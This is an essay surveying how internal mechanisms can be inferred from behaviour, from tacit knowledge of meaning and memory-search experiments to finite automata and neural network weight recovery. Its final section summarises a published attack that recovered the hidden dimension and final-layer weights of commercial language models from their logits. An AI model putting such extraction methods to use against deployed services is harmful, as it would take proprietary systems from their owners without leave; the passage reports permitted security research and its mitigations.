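Evans denied that speakers believe the axioms in the ordinary sense. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's argument with the example of a rat that avoids a food which once made it ill. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it avoids the food. A person with that belief might keep the food from her family, take small doses to build up resistance, or take a large one to kill herself, depending on what else she believed and wanted. Tacit knowledge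 that *a* denotes John is more like the rat's state, because it only helps the speaker understand and produce sentences containing *a*.

Evans therefore defined tacit knowledge in terms of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if, whenever she hears *a* with a predicate she knows, she judges the sentence true if and only if John has the corresponding property. She tacitly knows that *F* means bald if, whenever she hears *F* with a name she knows, she judges the sentence true if and only if the bearer of the name is bald.

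Someone who had memorised the list would make all the same judgements. Evans dealt with this by requiring dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning underlying states that cause the judgements. Tacit knowledge of the list would consist of a hundred such states, one for each sentence. A speaker who builds up meanings from words would have twenty, one for each word. Two of these states would together produce her response to any given sentence, and each state would play a part in her responses to ten sentences.

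The philosopher Martin Davies developed this idea in a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?" The five per cent is the difference between 20 axioms and 21. According to his mirror constraint, the causal structure of a speaker's abilities must match the structure of the derivations in the theory we attribute to her. If a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, a single state must help explain her understanding of all ten.

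*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophical essay on this debate, objects that such a state "isn't any form of knowledge", since the speaker need not grasp the concepts in the axioms or use them as reasons. This is a fair objection to the word "knowledge", but whether the speaker has twenty states or a hundred doesn't depend on what we call them.

### What is learned, lost and revised together

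Evans thought that the way people learn a language could show which states they have. Suppose we teach someone all ten sentences that contain a and all ten that contain F, which makes 19 sentences because Fa is in both groups. She has heard Ga ("John is happy") and Fb ("Harry is bald"), but not Gb. She should understand Gb and the other 80 remaining sentences without further lessons if she has a state for each word, but the 19 lessons should not help her with any of them if she has a separate state for each sentence.

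Success on the new sentences would show that she broke the old ones into parts while learning them. But she might afterwards have memorised all one hundred meanings and stopped using the parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this kind of knowledge to training wheels, which people remove once they have learned to ride a bicycle.

Evans's other kind of evidence, the pattern of loss after illness or injury, comes from speakers who have already learned the language. If an illness destroyed the ability to understand each of the hundred sentences independently with a probability of 0.1, the probability of losing all ten sentences containing the word *a* would be 10⁻¹⁰. Losing any other word would have been just as striking, but the chance of completely losing at least one of the twenty words is still only about two in a billion.

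Now suppose there is one state for each word, and the illness destroys each state with a probability of 0.05. Each sentence fails with a probability of just under 0.1, as before, because it depends on two states. But the probability that all ten sentences containing the word a fail is now about 0.05. Observing this pattern would favour the shared state over independent failures by a factor of about 500 million.

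The calculation is strong evidence against independent failures, but a speaker who had memorised the list could still lose sentences in groups. Davies imagined someone who stores the hundred meanings separately in the cells of a ten-by-ten grid. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and we can suppose one flows along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other along the columns, which correspond to predicates. If the supply to the row for a fails, the speaker loses every sentence containing a. She loses the same sentences as someone who has forgotten what a denotes, although she has no state that represents what a denotes.

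Davies concluded that tacit knowledge requires more than a common cause, because the cause must also be sensitive to the information in question. He suggested looking at what speakers revise together. Suppose a speaker discovers from one sentence that a refers to Henry, not John. If a single state holds the information about a, she should understand all ten sentences containing a differently. In the grid, the correction would change one cell and leave the other nine unchanged, because the nutrient that keeps a cell alive has no influence on its contents.

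Revision could also distinguish the theories with 20 and 21 axioms. Suppose people begin to use Fa to mean that John used to be bald, and change every other predicate in the same way. A speaker with one general rule for combining words could adopt the new usage by changing that rule, which would alter all one hundred sentences at once. A speaker with a separate version of the rule for each predicate would have to make ten changes, and we might find her using the new meaning with F and the old one with G.

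The 2020 essay asks why there could not also be a counterexample for revision like the one about nutrients. We can construct one by adding to the grid a process that responds to any correction by rewriting the rest of the row to match. The speaker would then revise all ten sentences together while still understanding each one by reading a single cell. An experimenter could expose this by asking about a second sentence before the process had finished, or by disabling the process and checking that she still understood everything. Davies could reply that the updating process treats the ten cells as information about one person. That seems right, but the speaker uses this information to maintain her memory, not to understand sentences, so a claim of tacit knowledge should specify which task the knowledge is supposed to explain.

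### Wright's objections and the replies

Wright thought the argument about the rat was probably decisive, but he doubted that Evans had given a reason to prefer axioms about words. A theorist could keep the list and add a purely causal claim, for example that one neural state is involved in the speaker's understanding of every sentence that contains a. The amended list would account for joint learning and loss equally well, without an axiom about what a denotes.

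According to the 2020 essay, the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if it has to yield the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about. But this doesn't seem enough, because the amended list yields the right meanings too. Davies's evidence from revision is a better answer. The added causal claim is also true of the speaker with the grid, if we count the supply of nutrients to a row as a neural state. So to predict that someone will revise all ten sentences when she learns about Henry, the theorist must add that the shared state carries the information that a denotes John, which is the axiom the amended list was supposed to do without.

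Wright also noticed that Evans described 20 states, although the theory he was defending had 21 axioms. The rule for combining words has no state of its own, because anyone with Evans's dispositions for a and F already understands Fa. Yet without the rule, nobody could derive any theorems from the other 20 axioms. The obvious repair is to match Evans's 20 states to the theory with 20 axioms. Experiments on revision could then test whether real speakers have a further state for the general rule.

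Another objection is that the definitions are circular, since Evans explains knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates and vice versa. Wright admits that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding a word, but he expects more from the description of a disposition. The circularity seems harmless if we describe all twenty states together, as a set in which each pair of a name state and a predicate state produces one specific judgement. We can then predict which sentences a speaker will lose together.

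Wright's last complaint is that philosophers had divided sentences into roughly the categories that the logician Gottlob Frege introduced, without collecting any data about how people learn or lose a language. If Evans was right, they needed such data before choosing the categories. Wright concedes that this omission may only show that Evans's account had made little impression on them.

Evans and Wright also disagreed about what would settle the matter. Evans thought a satisfactory account of the brain would be decisive. Wright replied that the evidence from learning and loss would determine which account of the brain to accept. The grid supports Evans here, because the pattern of loss is misleading and examining the memory itself would reveal the separate cells.

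Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. A theorist could first design a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and computes which way to fly, then investigate whether pigeons embody that program. The pigeon's physical states need not correspond one to one with the program's axioms. The proposal explains how a philosopher could usefully construct a theory of meaning without doing empirical research. But two programs might send a pigeon in the same direction every time. To find out which one the pigeon embodies, a theorist would have to compare the programs' structures with the causal structure inside the bird, which would require the mirror constraint or something close to it.

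### Whether neural networks qualify

Davies later asked whether a connectionist network, a neural network used as a model of thought, could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out the conditions Davies had arrived at by 1990. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, inputs that share a pattern of meaning must produce their outputs through a common internal cause, which Davies called causal systematicity. Third, those inputs must share some property that engages the common cause, as ten sentences of Evans's language share the letter a.

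Davies argued that networks lack such shared properties when they represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the same mechanism may not process both. Even if a network answered correctly about all one hundred sentences, the theory with twenty axioms would be only approximately true of its internal workings. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a similar position as the standard connectionist view. On that view, a theory of a language's rules describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not know those rules even tacitly, so in Quine's terms they fit the network without guiding it.

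Awkwardly, Davies's test puts such a network in the same category as a memorised list, even if the network can understand new sentences and the list can't. As for people, Davies argued in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* that our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers supports the hypothesis that thoughts have parts much as sentences do, and that this is at least apparently in tension with connectionism.

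Budding thinks that large language models meet a weaker version of the condition that Davies's networks failed. The models represent inputs with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, so they probably process them in similar ways. For single words, the models may satisfy the original condition at the start, because a transformer's starting list for a given token is typically the same wherever the token occurs, apart from any information about its position. It is uncertain whether the later layers use a common mechanism for every sentence containing the token.

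Budding's main evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who located activations that mattered for a model's factual answers and then edited the model. In her example, the researchers edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris, and its description of a walk to the tower then includes the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised each question and answer separately, an edit should have changed only one answer. This is another test of revision, but the researchers revise the network directly instead of teaching it a new fact.

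Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The experiment shows that one change can control many answers, but not that those answers had a single common cause before the change. If every question about the Eiffel Tower passes through the same part of the network, a strong enough change there could override every answer, even if the original model had stored the tower's location in several places.

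## Searching memory one item at a time or all at once

When people almost never make mistakes at a task, their answers reveal very little about how they do it. Psychologists therefore often record finer details of behaviour, such as how long each answer takes. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, used response times to study how people check whether a digit is on a short list they have just memorised. He concluded that they compare it with the remembered digits one at a time. Other psychologists soon found that searching the whole list at once could produce the same times.

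### Sternberg's experiment

In Sternberg's experiment, eight students at the University of Pennsylvania saw lists of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last digit, they got a warning signal and then saw a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the list in order. Sternberg rewarded both speed and accuracy, and the students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

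The mean response time rose in almost a straight line with the number of digits. The best-fitting line started at 397.2 milliseconds and rose by 37.9 milliseconds per digit, which gives about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list for a series of trials. The slope was 38.3 milliseconds per digit, so reusing one list had not made the search faster. According to Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, Sternberg reported in 1975 that the slope ranged from 35 to 45 milliseconds.

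Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn, and that one comparison takes about 38 milliseconds on average. That is about 26 digits a second, much faster than people can say digits to themselves, so he thought the search was probably separate from the silent rehearsal that the students reported. The line's intercept, 397.2 milliseconds, is the time taken by everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as recognising the test digit and pulling the lever.

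He also used the slopes to work out when the search stops. With six digits on the list, a "no" requires six comparisons. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, a "yes" would require only 3.5 on average, because the match is equally likely to be in any position. Each additional digit would then add about 38 milliseconds to a "no" but only 19 to a "yes". But in the second experiment, the two slopes differed by just 1.6 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.0. The first experiment gave a similar result for lists of two to six digits, although with a single digit "yes" was 50 milliseconds faster than "no". Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning that people go through the whole list even after finding the digit.

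Sternberg pointed out that an exhaustive search could save time, despite the extra comparisons, if checking for a match were slow. If each check took 100 milliseconds, six comparisons followed by one check would take 328 milliseconds, whereas checking after every comparison and stopping at the match would take 483 milliseconds on average.

### Comparisons that slow each other down

A parallel search, in which all the comparisons start together, could also make response times increase with the length of the list. If the time a comparison takes varies from trial to trial, the slowest of six comparisons will usually take longer than the slowest of two. Sternberg's data do rule out a parallel search in which all the comparisons end together after a fixed time, because response time would then not depend on the length of the list.

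Suppose the digits are compared all at once, and the comparison times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean m. A single comparison then takes m on average, the slowest of two takes 1.5m, and the slowest of three takes about 1.83m. Each further digit adds less time than the one before, so the graph of response time against the number of digits is curved. Sternberg calculated an upper limit on how steeply response time could rise for independent comparison times in general, and his data rose more steeply.

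Sternberg's calculation assumes that a comparison takes the same time whether it runs alone or alongside others. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, calls such a search "unlimited capacity" and notes that Sternberg's result did not rule out a vast class of limited-capacity parallel models. In these models the comparisons slow each other down, as they might if a person had a fixed amount of attention to divide among them. Townsend's earlier paper, *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, used models with exponentially distributed times to investigate when the two kinds of search can be told apart.

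An exponentially distributed time with rate v has a mean of 1/v, and the probability that it lasts longer than t is e^(−vt). It is also memoryless, so if a comparison has already been running for 50 milliseconds, its remaining time has the same distribution as when it started.

Suppose someone has memorised three digits and the test digit is not among them. In the serial model, they compare the test digit with one memorised digit at a time, and each comparison takes an exponentially distributed time with rate v. The total search time is the sum of these three times, so its mean is 3/v and its probability density is v³t²e^(−vt)/2.

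In the parallel model all three start together, and while k of them are unfinished, each runs at rate v/k. The search again has three stages:

1. With three unfinished comparisons, each has rate v/3. The probability that none has finished by time t is e^(−vt/3) × e^(−vt/3) × e^(−vt/3) = e^(−vt). The wait for the first to finish is therefore exponential with rate v.
2. The two others now run at rate v/2 each. Since exponential times have no memory, the time already spent on them makes no difference. The probability that neither finishes within a further time t is e^(−vt/2) × e^(−vt/2) = e^(−vt), so this wait also has rate v.
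3. The last comparison runs alone at rate v.

The total is again the sum of three independent exponential times with rate v, so the two models predict the same distribution of response times, not just the same average. If 1/v is 38 milliseconds, the search takes 114 milliseconds on average in both models, and about 58% of searches finish within that time. The argument works for a list of any length, so both models predict that the average response time rises in a straight line, by 38 milliseconds per digit. The predictions still match after adding the same time to both models for recognising the digit and pulling the lever, so running more trials would not distinguish them.

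Townsend points out that the mimicry is between mathematical descriptions, and that a parallel machine made of wires, gears or neurons would still work differently from a serial one. A parallel search starts on every digit at once, while a serial search starts on the last digit only after finishing the others. Someone who could observe when each comparison began could tell which search it was.

Some psychologists kept the serial interpretation because it seemed simpler, but Townsend replied that simplicity can favour the parallel one. After enough practice, response times in some search tasks almost stop rising with the number of items, which suggests a parallel search with hardly any limit on its capacity. It may be simpler to suppose that practice increased the capacity of a search that was always parallel than that it replaced a serial search with a parallel one. Townsend also noted that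 flat response times are much stronger evidence than rising ones. A serial searcher would have to speed up in exact proportion to the number of items to produce flat times, whereas rising times show only that capacity is limited somewhere.

### Making one comparison harder

One way to distinguish the models is to fill a display with targets, so that finding any one is enough for a "yes". A serial searcher can answer after checking the first item, however many there are. In most parallel models, more targets mean a faster answer, because the quickest of several comparisons tends to finish sooner than a single one. Townsend judged that experiments of this kind had mostly supported parallel processing. Constant response times, though, would not have ruled out the parallel model in the derivation, because its first comparison finishes at rate v regardless of how many are running.

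A more informative method keeps the number of items fixed and makes individual comparisons harder. It grew out of an idea Sternberg published in 1969. Suppose someone must complete two comparisons before answering, and each takes 40 milliseconds if easy and 60 if hard. The table gives the total time for a serial search and three kinds of parallel search.

| Search | Both easy | Only first hard | Only second hard | Both hard | Interaction contrast |
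|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Parallel, full speed | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −20 |
| Parallel, half speed until both finish | 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 | −40 |
| Parallel, full speed once one finishes | 80 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 0 |

The interaction contrast is the time with both comparisons hard, minus the two times with only one hard, plus the time with both easy. It measures whether making the second comparison harder adds as much time when the first is hard as when it is easy. In a serial search the two delays add up, so the contrast is zero. In a full-speed parallel search, a second hard comparison adds no time because the person is already waiting for the first, so the contrast is negative.

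The half-speed search in the third row could also have produced a straight line like Sternberg's. If three comparisons ran at a third of full speed and four at a quarter, each additional easy item would add 40 milliseconds. The contrast distinguishes this search from a serial one, which the line alone could not do.

In 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended the test from average times to whole distributions. They calculated the same contrast at every time t, using the survivor function S(t), the proportion of responses that take longer than t. In the serial row of the table, the contrast is −1 between 80 and 100 milliseconds, when only the easy pair is finished, and +1 between 100 and 120, when only the hard pair is still running. In the full-speed parallel row, it is −1 between 40 and 60 and zero everywhere else. Real times vary, so the steps become smooth curves. When both comparisons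 must finish, a serial search produces a dip followed by a peak of equal area, and a parallel search produces only a dip. This holds for distributions of any shape, not just exponential ones.

It does depend on selective influence, the assumption that making one comparison harder changes how long that comparison takes but not how long the other takes. The search in the last row of the table violates this assumption. Its two comparisons run at half speed until one finishes, and the other then runs at full speed. If the first is hard and the second easy, the easy one ends after 80 milliseconds. The hard one has by then done 40 milliseconds of work and needs another 20, so the total is 100, as in the serial search. But a hard second comparison takes 100 milliseconds when the first is easy and 120 when the first is also hard, so making the first harder prolongs the second.

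This search shares its capacity in the same way as the parallel model in the derivation. The test of whole distributions could not distinguish it from a serial search either, because the total amount of work is the same in both. A contrast of zero therefore fits both a serial search and a parallel search that reassigns its capacity perfectly, while a clearly negative contrast counts against both. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, warn that psychologists have often confused whether a search is serial or parallel with three other questions: when the search stops, whether the comparisons affect one another, and how much capacity there is. The last row shows why these questions have to be considered together.

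Experimenters in Belgrade applied the test to a task like Sternberg's. Five people memorised two made-up words and then saw a test word. They made a comparison hard by choosing a memorised word that sounded like the test word, such as MAL for NAL, and easy by choosing one that did not, such as FAS. The experimenters analysed the trials on which the correct answer was "no", since these require both comparisons.

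One person's results showed the serial pattern throughout. Another's showed the parallel pattern throughout, with contrasts of −37 and −43 milliseconds. The other three showed roughly the serial pattern when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list, and the parallel pattern when it came after two seconds. If the experimenters had averaged the five people's times, they would have found a contrast near zero and concluded that everyone searched serially. The effect of the delay is hard to trust with so few people. The serial patterns could also have come from a parallel search that divides its capacity among the words. The negative contrasts are harder to reconcile with Sternberg's account, unless a similar-sounding word also affected how quickly people dealt with the other word.

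Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and still considered a serial, exhaustive search the best explanation. He may well be right for many people under his original conditions, but the straight lines and equal slopes that made the theory famous are not enough to establish it.

### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

The psychologist John Anderson made a more general argument in his 1978 paper "Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery". Psychologists were then debating what people have in mind when they imagine a cup or a map. Stephen Kosslyn and others held that a mental image is like a picture, with parts arranged in a spatial layout that corresponds to the object's. Zenon Pylyshyn held that it is closer to a set of statements, or propositions, such as "the handle is on the left of the cup".

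In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler studied mental rotation by showing people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional figures and asking whether both showed the same shape. The time people took to answer "yes" rose linearly with the angle between the two figures, by about one second for every 60 degrees. This seemed to favour the view that they were turning a picture in their heads.

Anderson argued that a theory of representation predicts nothing until it also specifies the processes that operate on the representation. A theorist can therefore change the representation and adjust the processes to keep the same predictions. Suppose that, in one theory, the mind turns what a person sees into a picture, transforms the picture and reads off an answer. If each picture has its own description, then in a rival theory the mind can start from the description, turn it into the picture, apply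 the same transformation and turn the result back into a description. The translations cancel, as in Quine's argument about rabbits and their complements, so both theories predict the same answers.

In simple cases the rival theory does not need to translate. One theory might represent a clock hand as a filled cell in a ring of twelve, and another as a number from 1 to 12. The first rotates the hand by moving the filled cell one place at a time, while the second adds 1 at a time and goes back to 1 after 12. Both take four steps to get from 12 to 4, and more steps for larger rotations, so both predict that larger rotations take longer. Either theory could also make the move in one step, the first by emptying one cell and filling another four places away, and the second by adding 4. The assumption that the mind proceeds in small steps therefore explains the straight line in Shepard and Metzler's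 data, and that assumption is compatible with either kind of representation.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both published critiques in 1979. One objection was that Anderson's general method guarantees only the same answers, not the same timing, because translating a description into a picture and back requires extra operations, which should take extra time. Anderson's defence was that a theorist can treat the whole sequence as one basic operation and assume that it takes exactly as long as the original.

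That does preserve the mimicry, but if we may assign any duration to any operation, any theory of this kind can fit the times, including the pictorial one. Pylyshyn thought that a theory should explain why people behave as they do, so there should be independent reasons to believe that the mind has the operations the theory assumes. He proposed, for example, that what a person believes or wants should not change how a basic operation works. By that standard, he thought the evidence for mental pictures was weak. People know that real objects take time to turn, so when they are asked to imagine a rotation, they may make it take time as well.

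Anderson showed that response times can't settle the question unless psychologists have some other way to find out which operations are basic and how long they take. Pylyshyn was right that this did not prove the question unanswerable. Anderson thought that behaviour would not decide between pictures and propositions without decisive evidence from physiology.

Researchers have since found some of that evidence. The primary visual cortex maps the visual field so that neighbouring points in the field correspond to neighbouring points on the cortex. In 1995 Kosslyn and his colleagues scanned people who were imagining objects with their eyes closed. When people imagined larger objects, activity shifted towards the parts of the map that represent the outer visual field, as it would if they were looking at something larger. This shift alone might have been a side effect of imagining. But in 1999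 the same group used magnetic pulses to disrupt the area, and this slowed people's comparisons of striped patterns, whether they saw the patterns or only imagined them.

These results make it hard to argue that imagery never involves anything laid out like a picture. They don't show that the map is necessary for imagery, and some people with severe damage to the primary visual cortex still report vivid images. They also don't show that people mentally rotate an object by moving activity across the map, which a pictorial explanation of Shepard and Metzler's results would require.

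In 2010 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described a man, known as MX, who had suddenly lost the ability to visualise. He could still judge correctly whether two rotated figures had the same shape, but his response times did not rise with the angle between them in the usual way, so he was apparently using a different method.

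## Recovering a machine from its answers: finite automata and neural network weights

Sternberg and Townsend could not say in advance what kinds of mechanism a person's memory might contain. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore studied a simpler problem, in which the experimenter knows what kind of machine she has and only needs to find out which one it is. In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", he worked out how much she can learn by giving the machine inputs and recording its outputs.

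A sequential machine, or finite automaton, is always in one of a finite number of states. In Moore's version, each state has a fixed output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state.

### Two machines for parity

Both machines in the table read binary digits one at a time. The first keeps track of whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The second counts the ones in fours, returning to state A after state D.

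| Machine | State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Parity machine | Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |
| Counter | A (start) | 0 | A | B |
| Counter | B | 1 | B | C |
| Counter | C | 0 | C | D |
| Counter | D | 1 | D | A |

The two machines' outputs never differ. States A and C correspond to Even, and B and D to Odd, and corresponding states have the same output. The machines start in corresponding states, and either digit takes them to corresponding states again, so their states correspond after any number of digits. After 1101, for instance, the parity machine is in Odd and the counter is in D, and both output 1.

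Unlike the parity machine, the counter is in a different state after two ones than after four. But its outputs never depend on this difference, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can reveal it.

The standard procedure for removing such surplus states first groups the states by output, which puts A with C and B with D. It then checks whether each input takes all the members of a group to the same group, splits any group that fails this check, and repeats until nothing changes. Here a 0 leaves A and C where they are, while a 1 takes them to B and D, which are in the same group. B and D also pass the check, so neither group is split. Merging each group into a single state turns the counter into the parity machine.

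After discarding any states the machine can never reach, the procedure yields the minimal machine, the smallest one with the same behaviour. It is unique except for the names of its states. These states can be defined from behaviour alone. Two input histories lead to the same state if, whatever digits come next, the outputs after both are the same. For parity, 0 and 11 lead to the same state, but 1 leads to a different one.

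So behaviour does reveal part of the mechanism. Any machine that reports parity correctly for strings of any length must be in different states after even and odd counts of 1s, so it needs at least two states. The six-unit networks that He, Wu and colleagues trained on parity read the digits in order, so their activations after 110 must likewise differ from those after 100, or they would get some strings wrong. Behaviour doesn't reveal whether a machine also makes distinctions that never affect its answers, or how it physically keeps track of the ones that do.

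### How many tests are enough

If two machines with n and p states ever disagree, they disagree on some string of at most n + p − 2 inputs. Suppose the experimenter knows that a machine has at most four states and wants to check whether it behaves like the two-state parity machine. She only needs to test strings of 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 digits. There are 16 of these, and if she restarts the machine before each one and records the output after every digit, she also tests all the shorter strings. If every output is right, the machine will report parity correctly for strings of any length.

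The proof applies the sorting procedure to the states of both machines together, at most six states. Sorting them by output gives two groups. Looking one digit further ahead either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will change anything. Six states can form at most six groups, so starting from two groups, there can be at most four rounds of splitting.

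Testing strings of up to three digits would not be enough. Suppose a faulty counter stays in D after a further 1 instead of returning to A. It gives the right output for all of those strings, but after 1111 it outputs 1 instead of 0.

Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough to identify a machine. A counter with 1,000 states could get stuck after 999 ones and still pass every test with fewer than 1,000 digits. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. The limit therefore has to come from knowledge of how the machine is built. For example, a device with ten bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

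Even with a limit, the experiment may take too long. Moore considered machines that work like combination locks. A lock with 21 states might output 0 until it has received the right 20 binary digits in a row, and then output 1. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the experimenter may have to try nearly all of them to distinguish the lock from a machine that always outputs 0.

It also matters whether the experimenter can restart the machine. Moore described one with four states, of which only state 4 outputs 1. A 0 takes both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and a 1 takes both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. If the experimenter begins with a 0, she can never find out whether the machine started in state 1 or state 3. If she begins with a 1, she can never find out whether it started in state 1 or state 2. Moore compared this limitation to the uncertainty principle in physics. With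 a second copy in the same starting state, she could try 0 on one copy and 1 on the other. An experimenter can usually restart a program as often as she likes, but a person who has just done one trial of a memory experiment does not begin the next in the same state.

### Different weights, same outputs

Two neural networks can also differ internally but give the same output for every input. The table shows a network with one input, x, and two hidden units, along with two altered versions of it. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant called a bias to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0.

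| Version | Output | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 × ReLU(2x − 2) + 1 × ReLU(−x + 5) | 5 | 18 | 40 |
| Units reordered | 1 × ReLU(−x + 5) + 4 × ReLU(2x − 2) | 5 | 18 | 40 |
| First unit rescaled | 2 × ReLU(4x − 4) + 1 × ReLU(−x + 5) | 5 | 18 | 40 |

Reordering the units does not change the output because the order of a sum does not matter. In the last version, the first unit's incoming weight and bias are twice as large and its outgoing weight is half as large. At x = 3 the unit computes 8 instead of 4, but the network multiplies this by 2 instead of 4, so the unit still contributes 16. At x = 0 the unit outputs zero in both versions, because doubling a negative number leaves it negative. Any other positive factor would also work, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same outputs. A negative factor would change the outputs, because it would make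 the unit active below x = 1 instead of above it.

Both changes are harmless relabellings, because every unit still switches on for the same inputs and contributes the same amount to the output. For some networks, though, the ambiguity is more serious. Here are two that take two inputs, a and b, and output the larger:

- ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)
- ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

The first network starts with b and adds a − b if a is larger. The second starts with a and adds b − a if b is larger. For a = 7 and b = 2, the first computes 2 + 5 and the second computes 7 + 0. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, so they reach the same answers by different steps, like the loop and the formula for adding whole numbers.

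### Finding the units from the creases

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows that one can often recover the weights of a ReLU network from its outputs, up to reordering and rescaling. For example, the graph of a network with one input is made of straight pieces, with slope −1 up to x = 1, 7 from there to x = 5, and 8 after that. A unit switches on or off at each corner.

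The corner at x = 1 shows that one unit's bias is minus its incoming weight. The slope increases by 8 there, so the unit's outgoing weight times the absolute value of its incoming weight must be 8. Likewise, the corner at x = 5 shows that the second unit's bias is −5 times its incoming weight, and the slope increases by 1 there, so the same product is 1. The slope of −1 at the far left shows that only the second unit is active there. Together, these facts determine the two units except for their order and scale.

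With two inputs, the graph is a surface of flat pieces that meet in creases. A unit in the first layer produces a straight crease. Rolnick and Körding prove that the crease of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer, apart from vanishingly rare exceptions. The layer each unit belongs to can therefore be worked out from the bends, and the weight between two units from the size of the bend where their creases cross. In principle this works for networks of any depth.

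The theorem applies to networks in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. It assumes that adjacent flat pieces differ in slope, so that every unit leaves a visible crease. The two networks for the larger of a and b violate this assumption. In the first, two units switch at b = 0, but together they always contribute exactly b, so there is no crease. The theorem also assumes that the creases of any two connected units cross. If one unit is always off when another is on, a small change to the weight between them affects no output, so no experiment could determine that weight exactly. A non-negligible share of networks have this kind of ambiguity.

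In experiments on small networks with two or more layers, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer to very high accuracy. In two-layer networks, they also recovered the second layer to very high accuracy, though the method sometimes missed a small fraction of that layer's weights while getting the rest right. They used untrained networks as well as ones trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. Adding noise to the outputs would make the method fail.

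Moore's point about limits also applies to networks. Adding three units to the network with one input could produce a tiny spike between x = 7 and x = 7.001 without changing the output anywhere else. An experimenter whose measurements all fell outside that interval would recover a network with two units instead of five. To trust the result, she has to assume that the network has no creases too close together for her to notice.

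### What the logits of a language model reveal

Methods of this kind don't work on large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons, including that the inputs are tokens, which an experimenter can't change by a tiny amount to look for a crease. The models also contain parts the methods can't handle, such as attention, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on the last step, in which the model turns its final list of hidden numbers into logits. This step is simple because each token's logit is a weighted sum of those numbers.

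Imagine a model with four tokens and a final list of only two numbers, a and b. Let the four logits be a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Final hidden list | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| Third | (4, 7) | (4, 7, 11, −3) |

The third row of logits equals the first plus twice the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, because the model computes each row from a hidden list of only two numbers. The rank of a table of logits is the fewest rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. Here it is 2, so someone who saw only the logits could infer that the hidden list contains at least two numbers. The same reasoning works for a real model because its final hidden list, though it may contain thousands of numbers, is much shorter than its vocabulary.

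With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this principle to find the length of the list in some of its older commercial models. It was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed these lengths, as well as the results for two versions of GPT-3.5, which the researchers agreed not to publish. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

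The rank shows how many dimensions the model uses, which may be fewer than it has. GPT-2 Small, an open model, has a list of 768 numbers, but the method gave 757 because, at ordinary numerical precision, the model's final activations varied in only 757 independent directions. Similarly, the four-state counter's behaviour reveals only the two states it needs. A company could also make the list look longer than it is by adding random numbers that have very little effect on the predictions. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small and made its list appear to have 1,024 numbers.

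They also recovered the weights of the last step for ada and babbage, though only up to an ambiguity that no experiment on the outputs can remove. For example, the small model with four tokens could store s = a + b and d = a − b instead of a and b. Its logits would be unchanged if its last step computed them as (s + d)/2, (s − d)/2, s and d. Carlini and colleagues prove that some ambiguity of this kind exists for any transformer. They did not recover any of the earlier layers and saw no obvious way to extend the method to them.

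### When equal outputs require similar representations

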